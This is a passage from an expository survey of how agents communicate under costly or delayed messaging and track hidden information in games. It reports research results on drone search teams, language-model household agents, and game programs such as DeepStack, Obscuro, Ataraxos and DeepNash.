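The learned rule did better on the small grid, and the threshold of 0.5 did better on the large one. The large-grid result is weak evidence for the threshold, because Kaman's copy of IC3Net needed about 75 steps there, whereas its inventors reported 52. A better-tuned copy might have won. In a third task, three agents had to spread out to cover three landmarks. They sent messages all the time whatever the threshold, so any improvement must have come from the learned beliefs and not from choosing when to send.

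To compare beliefs, a program must also know its teammate's belief from the previous step. Somebody has to transmit that belief, and Kaman doesn't count this communication. Eight probabilities at eight bits each would take 64 bits per teammate at every step, which could be more than the rule saves by sending fewer messages.

### What 18 bits can carry

A team can avoid that problem by keeping its shared beliefs in one place. Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, simulated six drones searching a grid of 1,024 cells for eight survivors. A coordinator at the base combines the reports that get through and broadcasts the result. Each drone's belief is the broadcast belief plus its own undelivered readings, so a drone always knows part of what its teammates believe. Combining reports takes one addition per cell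 and reading, because the program stores log odds.

A drone gives each possible message a value and sends it only if that value outweighs the radio resources needed to deliver it. Rezazadeh and colleagues measure those resources in channel uses, the smallest units of radio transmission. An 18-bit message sent slowly takes 72 channel uses and has a 94% chance of arriving at a typical signal strength. Sent faster, it takes 12 and has a 56% chance. Counting repeats, a successful delivery takes about 76 channel uses at the slow speed and 21 at the faster one. The drone should therefore use the faster speed for messages barely worth sending and send vital messages slowly, since they are then more likely to arrive.

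They compared this rule with several other ways of reporting, over 100 simulated searches each:

| What the drones send | Bits per message | Seconds to find everyone | Channel uses (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An English status report | about 1,480 | 151 | 90 |
| Raw sensor scores | 218 | 134 | 79 |
| A structured update every second | 33, plus 5 per detection | 79 | 41 |
| Purpose-built messages, only when worth the price | 18 for a survivor or destination, 34 or more for readings | 73 | 12 |
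| Everything, over a free and perfect link | not applicable | 61 | 0 |

Ten of the 18 bits identify one of the 1,024 cells. English reports slowed the search partly because each one occupied the radio for at least eight seconds, so news of a confirmed survivor was delayed by 33 seconds on average. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that English was bound to do worse in this comparison. Real packets also carry headers, and a 64-bit header reduces the ratio between the longest and shortest messages from about 82 to 19.

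In the harder test, Rezazadeh and colleagues compared their rule with periodic reports. They tried 38 versions of the reports and kept the one that met a set target with the least radio time. Their rule met the same target with between 1.2 and 8.5 times fewer channel uses. The advantage was smallest in the ordinary search and largest when drones with a very weak link had to reach survivors before a deadline. Where radio time was plentiful or the team had only two drones, sending everything on a schedule was faster.

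The study also tested how accurately a drone must estimate a message's value. The most elaborate method predicts what each teammate would do with and without the message. In 15 comparisons with two crude substitutes, the size of the message and the age of its contents, it did significantly better only once, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Errors that typically multiplied or divided the value by seven also did little harm in most settings. But in the ordinary search, when the values had nothing to do with a message's content, the drones used more radio time than periodic reports did.

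One explanation is that a single message rarely affects what a teammate does. In 914 sampled decisions, a message changed where a teammate went next only 6% to 12% of the time. A detailed model of teammates' decisions was therefore hardly worth computing for these drones. A team whose members must act together, like the two robots lifting a beam, may need a more detailed model. These results come from two kinds of mission in one simulator.

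### Messages that arrive late

Messages can also be delayed. If every observation reaches the whole team one step late, with no penalty for sending it, the players share everything except their latest observations. With two possible observations, each player then has only two types at every step, however long the mission. A delay of five steps gives 32 types, whereas without messages the number doubles at every step. Planning is therefore harder with delayed sharing than with instant sharing, but much easier than with no messages.

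Al-Husseini and colleagues treat delay, silence, free sharing and priced messages as special cases of one model, in which the time until a player can next communicate is random. That time may depend on what the players do, as when an aircraft flies into an area where someone is jamming its signals. Players read and write a shared record while connected, but remember only their own actions and observations while cut off.

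Waiting for a delayed message can cost more than sending it. Suppose the rescue robots' reports take one turn to arrive, and each message and each turn of waiting costs the team 1. Each robot reports if it has two west readings, and then both wait a turn. They have to wait on every mission, even if neither has anything to report, because a robot can't know that its teammate sent nothing until a report would have arrived. After message and waiting costs, the team's expected payoff is 8.96 − 0.68 − 1 = 7.28, compared with 6.66 for leaving immediately without reports. If a turn of waiting costs more than about 1.6, the robots should leave immediately.

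Software agents that run on language models face both costs, since writing a message uses up a turn in which the agent could have acted. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, studied pairs of such agents doing simulated household chores, where each message takes up time and arrives one step late. Most earlier programs for these tasks rely on frequent conversation. Seo and colleagues' program instead lists the assumptions behind its possible actions, such as "the cupcake is in the living room", and arranges them in a tree up to three levels deep. At the end of each branch is an action, which may be a message, with the score

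likelihood of the assumptions × gain if they hold − cost of the action.

Suppose the agent thinks the cupcake is in the living room with probability 0.4, finding it is worth 0.8, and walking there costs 0.2. Going there scores 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.12. If there is a 0.3 chance that the cupcake is elsewhere and the partner knows where, and asking costs 0.05, then asking scores 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.19, so the agent sends a message. The language model estimates the likelihoods and gains because calculating them exactly would require solving the intractable planning problem.

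Seo and colleagues compared the program with four others that communicate more, using three small language models. With GPT-4o mini, it finished the first set of chores in 43 steps on average and sent 1.7 messages per task, while the others took 47 to 64 steps and sent 6 to 10 messages. In a second set, where the agents carry objects to a destination, it delivered 88% of the objects with fewer than four messages, compared with 81% and 44 messages for the best competitor. The program also came first with the other two models, though sometimes by a small margin.

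Sending fewer messages didn't always reduce computation. In the carrying task, the program used about 198,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The competitor that used the fewest tokens needed 113,000 and delivered 63% of the objects. The agents partly replaced messages with computation, which helps when messages use up turns but may not when computation is billed.

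Removing messages altogether didn't work well with people. Twelve volunteers worked with three versions of the program, one that chose when to send messages, one that never sent any and one that sent a message before every physical action. They rated the selective version highest on all four questions, including how much they trusted it. In interviews, they complained that constant messages disrupted their work and that the silent version left them unsure what it was trying to do.

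## Tracking beliefs under a time limit

Members of a team can ask each other what they have seen. A player facing an opponent has to infer it, often with a clock running. Board games and card games give the best measurements of what this costs, because programs can play each other thousands of times under different time limits. Programs that reached the level of the best human players have handled beliefs in four ways:

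| Game | What is hidden | What the program keeps during play | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player Texas hold'em | 1,326 possible hands per player | A number for every hand | Under 5 seconds |
| Fog of War chess | Up to about a billion positions | Every possible position, of which it analyses a few hundred | 5 seconds in most tests |
| Stratego | More than 10³³ arrangements of pieces | A neural network that generates likely arrangements | 1.3 seconds |
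| Generals.io | The opponent's base and armies | No explicit beliefs | Under 0.5 seconds |

### Why a player must plan for cards it does not hold

A chess program can analyse the current position and ignore how the game got there, but a poker program can't, because the best move depends on what each player would have done with other cards. The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a small example with three cards. Each player pays one chip and gets a jack, a queen or a king. Player 1 may then bet another chip. If so, Player 2 can fold and lose one chip, or call, in which case the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other.

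Suppose player 1 always bets with a king, never bets with a queen, and bluffs with a jack a third of the time. If player 2 has a queen and sees a bet, player 1 has a king with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. Calling then earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1 on average, the same as folding. If player 1 never bluffed, folding would be better, and if player 1 always bluffed, calling would be better. Player 2's best reply to a king depends on what player 1 would have done with a jack. Player 1 also gains from planning the bluffs. A king earns 1 chip if queens always fold, but 7/6 on average if the bluffs lead queens to call a third of the time.

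An onlooker who knows both strategies but sees no cards would conclude from the bet that player 1 has a king with probability 3/4, a jack with probability 1/4 and a queen with probability 0. Because player 2 can't have the same card as player 1, the probabilities for player 2 become 3/8 for a jack, 1/2 for a queen and 1/8 for a king. These six probabilities, together with the public history of the game, are the game's public belief state.

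*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses an imaginary referee to explain why a player can treat a public belief state like a position in chess. Two players each get one of 52 cards but can't look at it. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each card, which takes 156 probabilities. The referee looks at the player's card and picks an action using the probabilities announced for it. Everyone can then update the same 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, so nobody has private information. This game is strategically identical to the ordinary one, as long as the players in the ordinary game know each other's strategies. In Texas hold'em, where a hand has two cards, the same construction needs 2 × 1,326 = 2,652 probabilities.

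Without these probabilities, a position has no definite value. Brown and colleagues show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the result counts double if either player chooses scissors. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, every action earns 0 on average, so a program that looks one move ahead and uses these values has no basis for choosing the best strategy over any other mixture.

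### Solving the rest of a poker hand

Two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Early programs solved a simplified game with about 10¹⁴ decision points before play began, then treated each real situation as the nearest one in the simplified game. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report that an opponent could make each of four such programs lose more than four times as much as it would by folding every hand.

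Two programs from 2017 did better by computing part of their strategy during the game. One was Libratus, the first to defeat top professionals at this form of poker. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), it used a precomputed table for the first half of each hand because its method always solved through to the end of the hand, which took too long from an early position. In the second half, it repeatedly solved the rest of the hand in finer detail. It could also add a bet size missing from the original plan to the new calculation. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) found this much better than treating the bet as a similar one in the plan.

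A program that solves only the rest of a game can go wrong if it assumes that the opponent has played as expected so far. In the three-card game, if player 2 has a queen and relies on the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, calling and folding seem equally good, so player 2 might always call. Player 1 could then stop bluffing and earn 1.5 with each king instead of 7/6.

DeepStack, the other program, avoids this mistake by keeping no probabilities for the opponent's hands. It stores two lists of 1,326 numbers. One is its own range, the probabilities an onlooker would give to each hand it might hold. The other sets a limit for each hand the opponent might hold, on how much that hand may earn on average. DeepStack uses the lists as follows:

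1. When it has to act, it looks for a strategy for the rest of the game, covering every hand it might hold, that keeps each of the opponent's hands within its limit.
2. It takes the action that this strategy gives for its real hand.
3. It updates its own range by Bayes's rule, using the strategy it has just computed, and replaces the limits with the values from the new solution.
4. When new cards appear on the table, it removes the hands that contain them from its range and looks up the matching limits in its last solution. When the opponent acts, it changes neither list.

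The three-card game shows how limits on player 1's earnings can replace beliefs about player 1's card. Suppose player 2's original plan lets player 1 earn at most −1 with a jack and at most 7/6 with a king. When player 1 bets, player 2 calls with a king, folds a jack, and calls with a queen with probability c. Player 1 then earns (−1 − 3c)/2 on average by betting with a jack, which is at most −1 only if c is at least 1/3. Betting with a king earns player 1 (2 + c)/2 on average, which is at most 7/6 only if c is at most 1/3. To keep both limits, player 2 must therefore call with a queen exactly a third of the time, and can work this out without knowing the probability that player 1 has a king.

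Even so, solving to the end of a hand takes too long when the hand has just begun. DeepStack therefore looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the values after that. The network's inputs include both players' ranges, because the values depend on them. The opponent's range comes from the strategies that DeepStack tries out while solving, not from the opponent's past actions. Looking four actions ahead reduces the 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷, and considering only two or three bet sizes reduces them further to about 10⁷. DeepStack could solve a game of that size in under five seconds on a single graphics card. In a study of 44,000 hands, it beat professional players by a statistically significant margin.

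Moravčík and colleagues proved that DeepStack's method comes as close to equilibrium as desired if the network's errors are small enough and the program computes for long enough. But the proof requires DeepStack to consider every bet size, which it can't do at normal playing speed.

DeepStack's developers trained it on about 11 million randomly generated poker situations, most of which would rarely come up in a real game. In 2020 Brown and colleagues built ReBeL, a program that learns from the public belief states that arise when it plays against itself. It beat a top professional while using far less expert knowledge of poker than earlier programs. Brown and colleagues also proved that the method converges to an equilibrium, but only in two-player zero-sum games.

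In this research, solving the rest of a game "safely" guarantees only that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the original plan, which may be poor. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example in which player 1 tries to match player 2's choice of heads or tails. A match earns 1, a mismatch 0 and forfeiting −1. The original plan is to forfeit half the time and play heads otherwise, which earns 0 against heads and −0.5 against tails. Any strategy that does at least this well counts as safe, including the original plan with its pointless forfeits. Kubíček and colleagues also require player 1 to play sensibly if player 2 continues when stopping would be as good. In their experiments, this could make the overall strategy less than half as exploitable, with little extra computation.

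These methods suit poker because it has little hidden information. There are about 1.6 million ways to deal two hands, and a program can avoid going through every pair. For example, it can sort hands by strength and keep running totals. Zhang and Sandholm point out that the work then grows with the number of hands one player might have, not the number of pairs.

### Sampling positions in Fog of War chess

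In Fog of War chess, each player sees only the squares their own pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the king. A player's information set, the positions they cannot tell apart, can contain a billion positions. Poker methods work with the whole common-knowledge set, which here can contain about 4 × 10¹⁸. For example, if the pawns have locked together and both sides have shuffled their other pieces behind them, each side has about two billion possible arrangements that the other cannot see, and any pair of these arrangements may be in the common-knowledge set.

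Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, never computes that set. It keeps a list of all the positions that fit what it has seen, which usually has fewer than a million entries and had about 17,000 on average in a test of 1,000 games. Even this is too many to analyse in a few seconds. On each turn, the program:

1. updates the list by working out every position the opponent's move could have led to;
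2. takes the possible positions it has already analysed and, if there are fewer than 256, adds others from the list at random;
3. builds a small game from these positions and the analysis it saved from its last turn;
4. alternates between computing an approximate equilibrium of this game and looking further ahead, until time runs out;
5. picks a move at random from at most three of the best, or simply plays the best if its strategy doesn't seem safe enough.

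In an average position, 256 is about 1.5% of the possibilities, so the small game may leave out the real position. For each position it adds, Obscuro assumes that the opponent can see the whole board. This is cautious, but if Obscuro assumed it everywhere, it would never bluff. It does bluff, because the opponent is still uncertain in the positions saved from earlier turns. In one game, it moved a bishop to a square where the opponent could recapture only by risking their queen, because they didn't know whether Obscuro's own queen was defending the bishop.

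Obscuro also limits how many levels of belief about belief it considers. Suppose the real position is A, but Obscuro cannot rule out B. If B were real, the opponent could not rule out C, and if C were real, Obscuro could not rule out D. Obscuro keeps A, B and C but drops D, because it can rule D out and, as far as it can tell, so can the opponent. These chains can be long even early in a game. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions, each reachable in two moves by each side, that are nine links apart.

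Dropping D can cause errors, because Obscuro would have to play the same way in C and D if it couldn't tell them apart. Without D, it can plan for C as if it would know C was real. It may then expect the opponent, who thinks C is possible, to fear a reply that Obscuro would never make. The method therefore has no guarantee of safety, even relative to Obscuro's own earlier plan.

Obscuro played 20 games over two days against the world's top-ranked player, winning 16 and losing four. It won 97 of 100 games against weaker human players and scored 85% over 1,000 games against the best earlier program. For the games against humans, it ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor, whereas most earlier programs that used search to beat the best humans ran on large computing clusters.

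Zhang and Sandholm measured what each part of the design contributed by replacing it and playing the full program against the altered one:

| Change to Obscuro | Score of the full program |
|---|---|
| A simple count of material and visible squares instead of a strong chess engine's evaluation | 81.9% |
| No limit of three moves when choosing at random | 70.2% |
| Strategy fixed at last turn's plan in positions that only the opponent considers possible | 58.0% |
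| Equal weights for everything the opponent might know | 53.3% |
| Both players explore when looking ahead, instead of one at a time | 53.3% |

The largest loss came from judging positions badly, which has little to do with beliefs. But every altered version kept the full list of possible positions, so the table can't show how much that list helps.

They also tested how much extra thinking time helps. Each row of the next table covers 10,000 games between the program with the stated thinking time and the same program with half that time. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%.

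| Time per move | Score against half the time | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 second | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 second | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 seconds | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 seconds | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

If the gains add up, 256 times as much thinking time adds about 240 points, which gives an expected score of 80%, the same as Obscuro's score against the best human player. Doubling the time adds about a third as many points at the long limits as at the short ones. In matches between programs, Zhang and Sandholm applied the limits only to the search and did not count the time Obscuro spent listing the possible positions, so the table leaves out the time needed to keep beliefs exact.

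Obscuro depends on two features of Fog of War chess. The list of possible positions has to fit in memory, and it does because good players work hard to find out where the enemy's pieces are. Obscuro also needs a reliable way to evaluate a position when all the pieces are visible, which decades of work on ordinary chess have provided. For games without such an evaluation, Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning one. They also suggest sampling positions with a model of how the opponent behaves instead of uniformly.

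### A network that guesses hidden pieces

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see where the enemy's pieces are, but learn a piece's rank only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so no program can keep a list of them all. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built Ataraxos, a program that learns to generate likely arrangements instead, and describe it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2026).

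Ataraxos first learned strategies for arranging and moving pieces by playing 163 million games against itself. A second neural network, the belief network, then trained on more of these games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces at each position from what the player could see. The game records supplied the correct answers.

The belief network predicts the pieces one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. Suppose two pieces remain hidden, a spy and a scout, and each is equally likely to be in either place. The network can give the first piece a 50% chance of being the spy. If it draws "spy", it gives the second a 100% chance of being the scout. A program that kept separate probabilities for each piece would draw two spies a quarter of the time. The network can produce as many samples as the program has time to use, so it never has to store a probability for every arrangement.

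On each turn, Ataraxos:

1. draws a set of possible arrangements from the belief network;
2. tries each candidate move in these arrangements and plays on for up to 40 turns, with its own move network choosing for both sides;
3. averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for each candidate;
4. raises the probabilities of the moves with high values, with a penalty for straying from the network's original strategy;
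5. picks a move at random with the new probabilities.

The penalty determines how strongly the estimates affect the choice. In the standard form of this update, a penalty weight of 0.02 means that an advantage of 0.02 in estimated value multiplies a move's odds by about 2.7, and an advantage of 0.1 multiplies them by about 150. Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of this and other settings on playing strength:

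| Version | Seconds per move on one graphics processor | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 200 simulations, 10 turns deep | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 200 simulations, 40 turns deep | 0.50 | 2189 |
| 1,000 simulations, 40 turns deep | 1.26 | 2218 |
| The same, with beliefs that suit an opponent who moves at random | 1.07 | 2148 |
| The same as the fourth, without the penalty for straying from the network | 1.26 | 1733 |

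The learned beliefs add about 70 points and take an extra 0.19 seconds per move. Raising the number of simulations from 200 to 1,000 takes four times as much extra time and adds only 29 points. This comparison is rough, because each rating has a margin of error of 30 to 50 points. The result in the last row is much clearer. Without the penalty, the program was far weaker with search than without it, because it exploited quirks in its own move network that other opponents don't share.

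Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and finished with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. He had a financial incentive to win, and because he knew the program would not adapt to him, he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. In Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per side, he played 50 games against the network alone and then 50 against the network with search. Counting draws as half a win, the network scored 55% alone and 67% with search, even though he had already learned much about its style by the second 50 games.

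Training used 16 processors for a week, plus four processors for four days for the belief network, and cost less than $8,000. The belief network used an eighth of the processor time. Training took as much processor time as searching nearly nine million moves at 1.26 seconds each, so the method is worthwhile for a game that people play repeatedly but not for a single negotiation.

The belief network estimates another player's hidden information by assuming that player uses the same strategy as Ataraxos. This assumption is almost exactly right when copies of Ataraxos play together in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Over 10,000 games for each number of players, the copies averaged 24.65 out of 25 with two players, 24.86 with three, 24.85 with four and 24.41 with five, the best results so far. The average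 also rose with each additional player who used search.

A human opponent in Stratego plays differently, so the samples come from the wrong distribution. Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network with random disruptions to help it cope better with unfamiliar positions, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm note in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) that relying on any fixed belief about an opponent's past play can make a strategy highly exploitable. Their method extends DeepStack's safeguard to games too large to list in full by training a small extra network that lets the opponent choose between continuing and taking a fixed payoff.

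Ataraxos also changes its strategy by only one step per move, which limits both the harm and the benefit of searching. Kubicek and colleagues instead keep training the strategy during the game, and retrain the belief network alongside it because a new strategy makes the old beliefs out of date. In Battleship, this method won more than 80% of games against an opponent without the extra training, while the single step brought only a small gain. More time did not always help. In two small card games, the safer method slightly worsened strategies already close to equilibrium, probably because of random errors in the training. In large games, versions that considered only the positions possible for one player seemed to do worse with more computation.

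### Playing without explicit beliefs

A program can also do all its computing beforehand and keep no probabilities for what is hidden, as DeepMind's DeepNash does in Stratego. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, judged search intractable because a program would first have to estimate the opponent's private information. DeepNash's neural network takes the public facts as input, including the ranks each enemy piece could still have and the last 40 moves, and returns a probability for each move. It learned by playing against itself, with a method that steers the strategy towards equilibrium.

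DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and reached third place in its rankings. Sokota and colleagues argue that this result overstates its strength, because most strong players had left the site by then and its opponents did not know they were playing a program whose strategy never changed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues also estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train, several hundred times as much as Ataraxos. Part of that gap is due to training efficiency, since Ataraxos's network plays well even without search or beliefs.

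Explicit beliefs are hardest to maintain when decisions are due quickly. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, both players move simultaneously every half second. They capture territory to raise armies, see only the area around their own cells, and try to find and take the opponent's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for seven days on four graphics processors. An ordinary laptop processor could run it fast enough for live games.

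The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of play and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, a bot that does track beliefs explicitly. Human.exe follows enemy armies along the routes they might have taken out of sight and infers the enemy base's location from changes in the public scoreboard. These 13 wins are weak evidence against tracking beliefs, because Human.exe chooses its moves by hand-written rules, which may fully explain its losses.

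The network's designers did not give it a belief about the base's location, but it seems to have learned one. Straka and colleagues examined the network's 56 attention heads, the components that decide which parts of the input to combine, over 2,048 games. One of them focuses on where the base is likely to be:

| Stage of the game | Focus on the correct patch of the map | Focus at most one patch away |
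|---|---|---|
| Before the players meet | 3% | 23% |
| After they meet, base not yet seen | 32% | 79% |
| Base seen | 94% | 99% |

A random guess would be right 1.6% of the time and within one patch 12% of the time. In one game, the focus narrowed even when no new enemies appeared, perhaps because an opponent who lived nearby would already have attacked. Straka and colleagues did not test whether the program's moves depend on this component. But the result suggests that training can leave an implicit belief inside the network even when the designers built in no explicit one.

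### What a fixed strategy loses

A program that has finished learning before the game starts uses the same strategy against every opponent. It can react to the moves so far, which are part of its input, but it doesn't learn that a particular person bluffs too often. The Generals.io program won 70% of its games against humans rated 100 or more and 88% against those rated below 80. It lost about one game in eight to much weaker players, and nobody has measured how many of those games it could have won by adapting.

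Search alone does not make a program adapt to its opponent again. Obscuro aims for equilibrium and keeps no model of its opponent either. In one endgame where it was slightly behind, it found a rook sacrifice that had a 50% chance of winning at once against any opponent. Zhang and Sandholm point out that this is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but that a patient player would probably beat a weak one without taking the risk. Albrecht's programs, which compare an opponent's actions with a list of types, can adjust for such differences. But a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit a weakness may itself become exploitable if it has misjudged the opponent.

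A fixed strategy also comes with weaker guarantees. Perolat and colleagues' learning method provably converges to equilibrium in its exact form, but a neural network only approximates that method. Measuring how exploitable the resulting strategy is requires finding the best possible reply to it, which is intractable in Stratego. Matches are therefore the only evidence, and the 42 wins on Gravon show how much they depend on who plays and what the players know. Ataraxos has no such guarantee either, so its result against an expert who was free to probe for weaknesses is stronger evidence than its wins against other programs.

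### Games where the possibilities are known

All these games had complete but imperfect information, since every opponent wanted only to win and only cards, pieces and moves were hidden. The rules also fixed what could be hidden. A poker hand is one of 1,326, a Stratego army always has the same 40 pieces, and a Fog of War chess game starts from a position that both players know. None of the programs could therefore meet an opponent whose true type was missing from its list of possible types.

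The firm considering entry has none of these advantages. It doesn't know every way an incumbent might differ from the ones it has imagined, and both firms can lose from a price war, so a strategy that is safe in poker may be a poor one in a market. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for problems that a computer can simulate quickly and accurately. But Ataraxos's belief network learned from millions of games with a record of what the opponent really had, while a firm has seen only a handful of incumbents and may never have found out which of them were tough.
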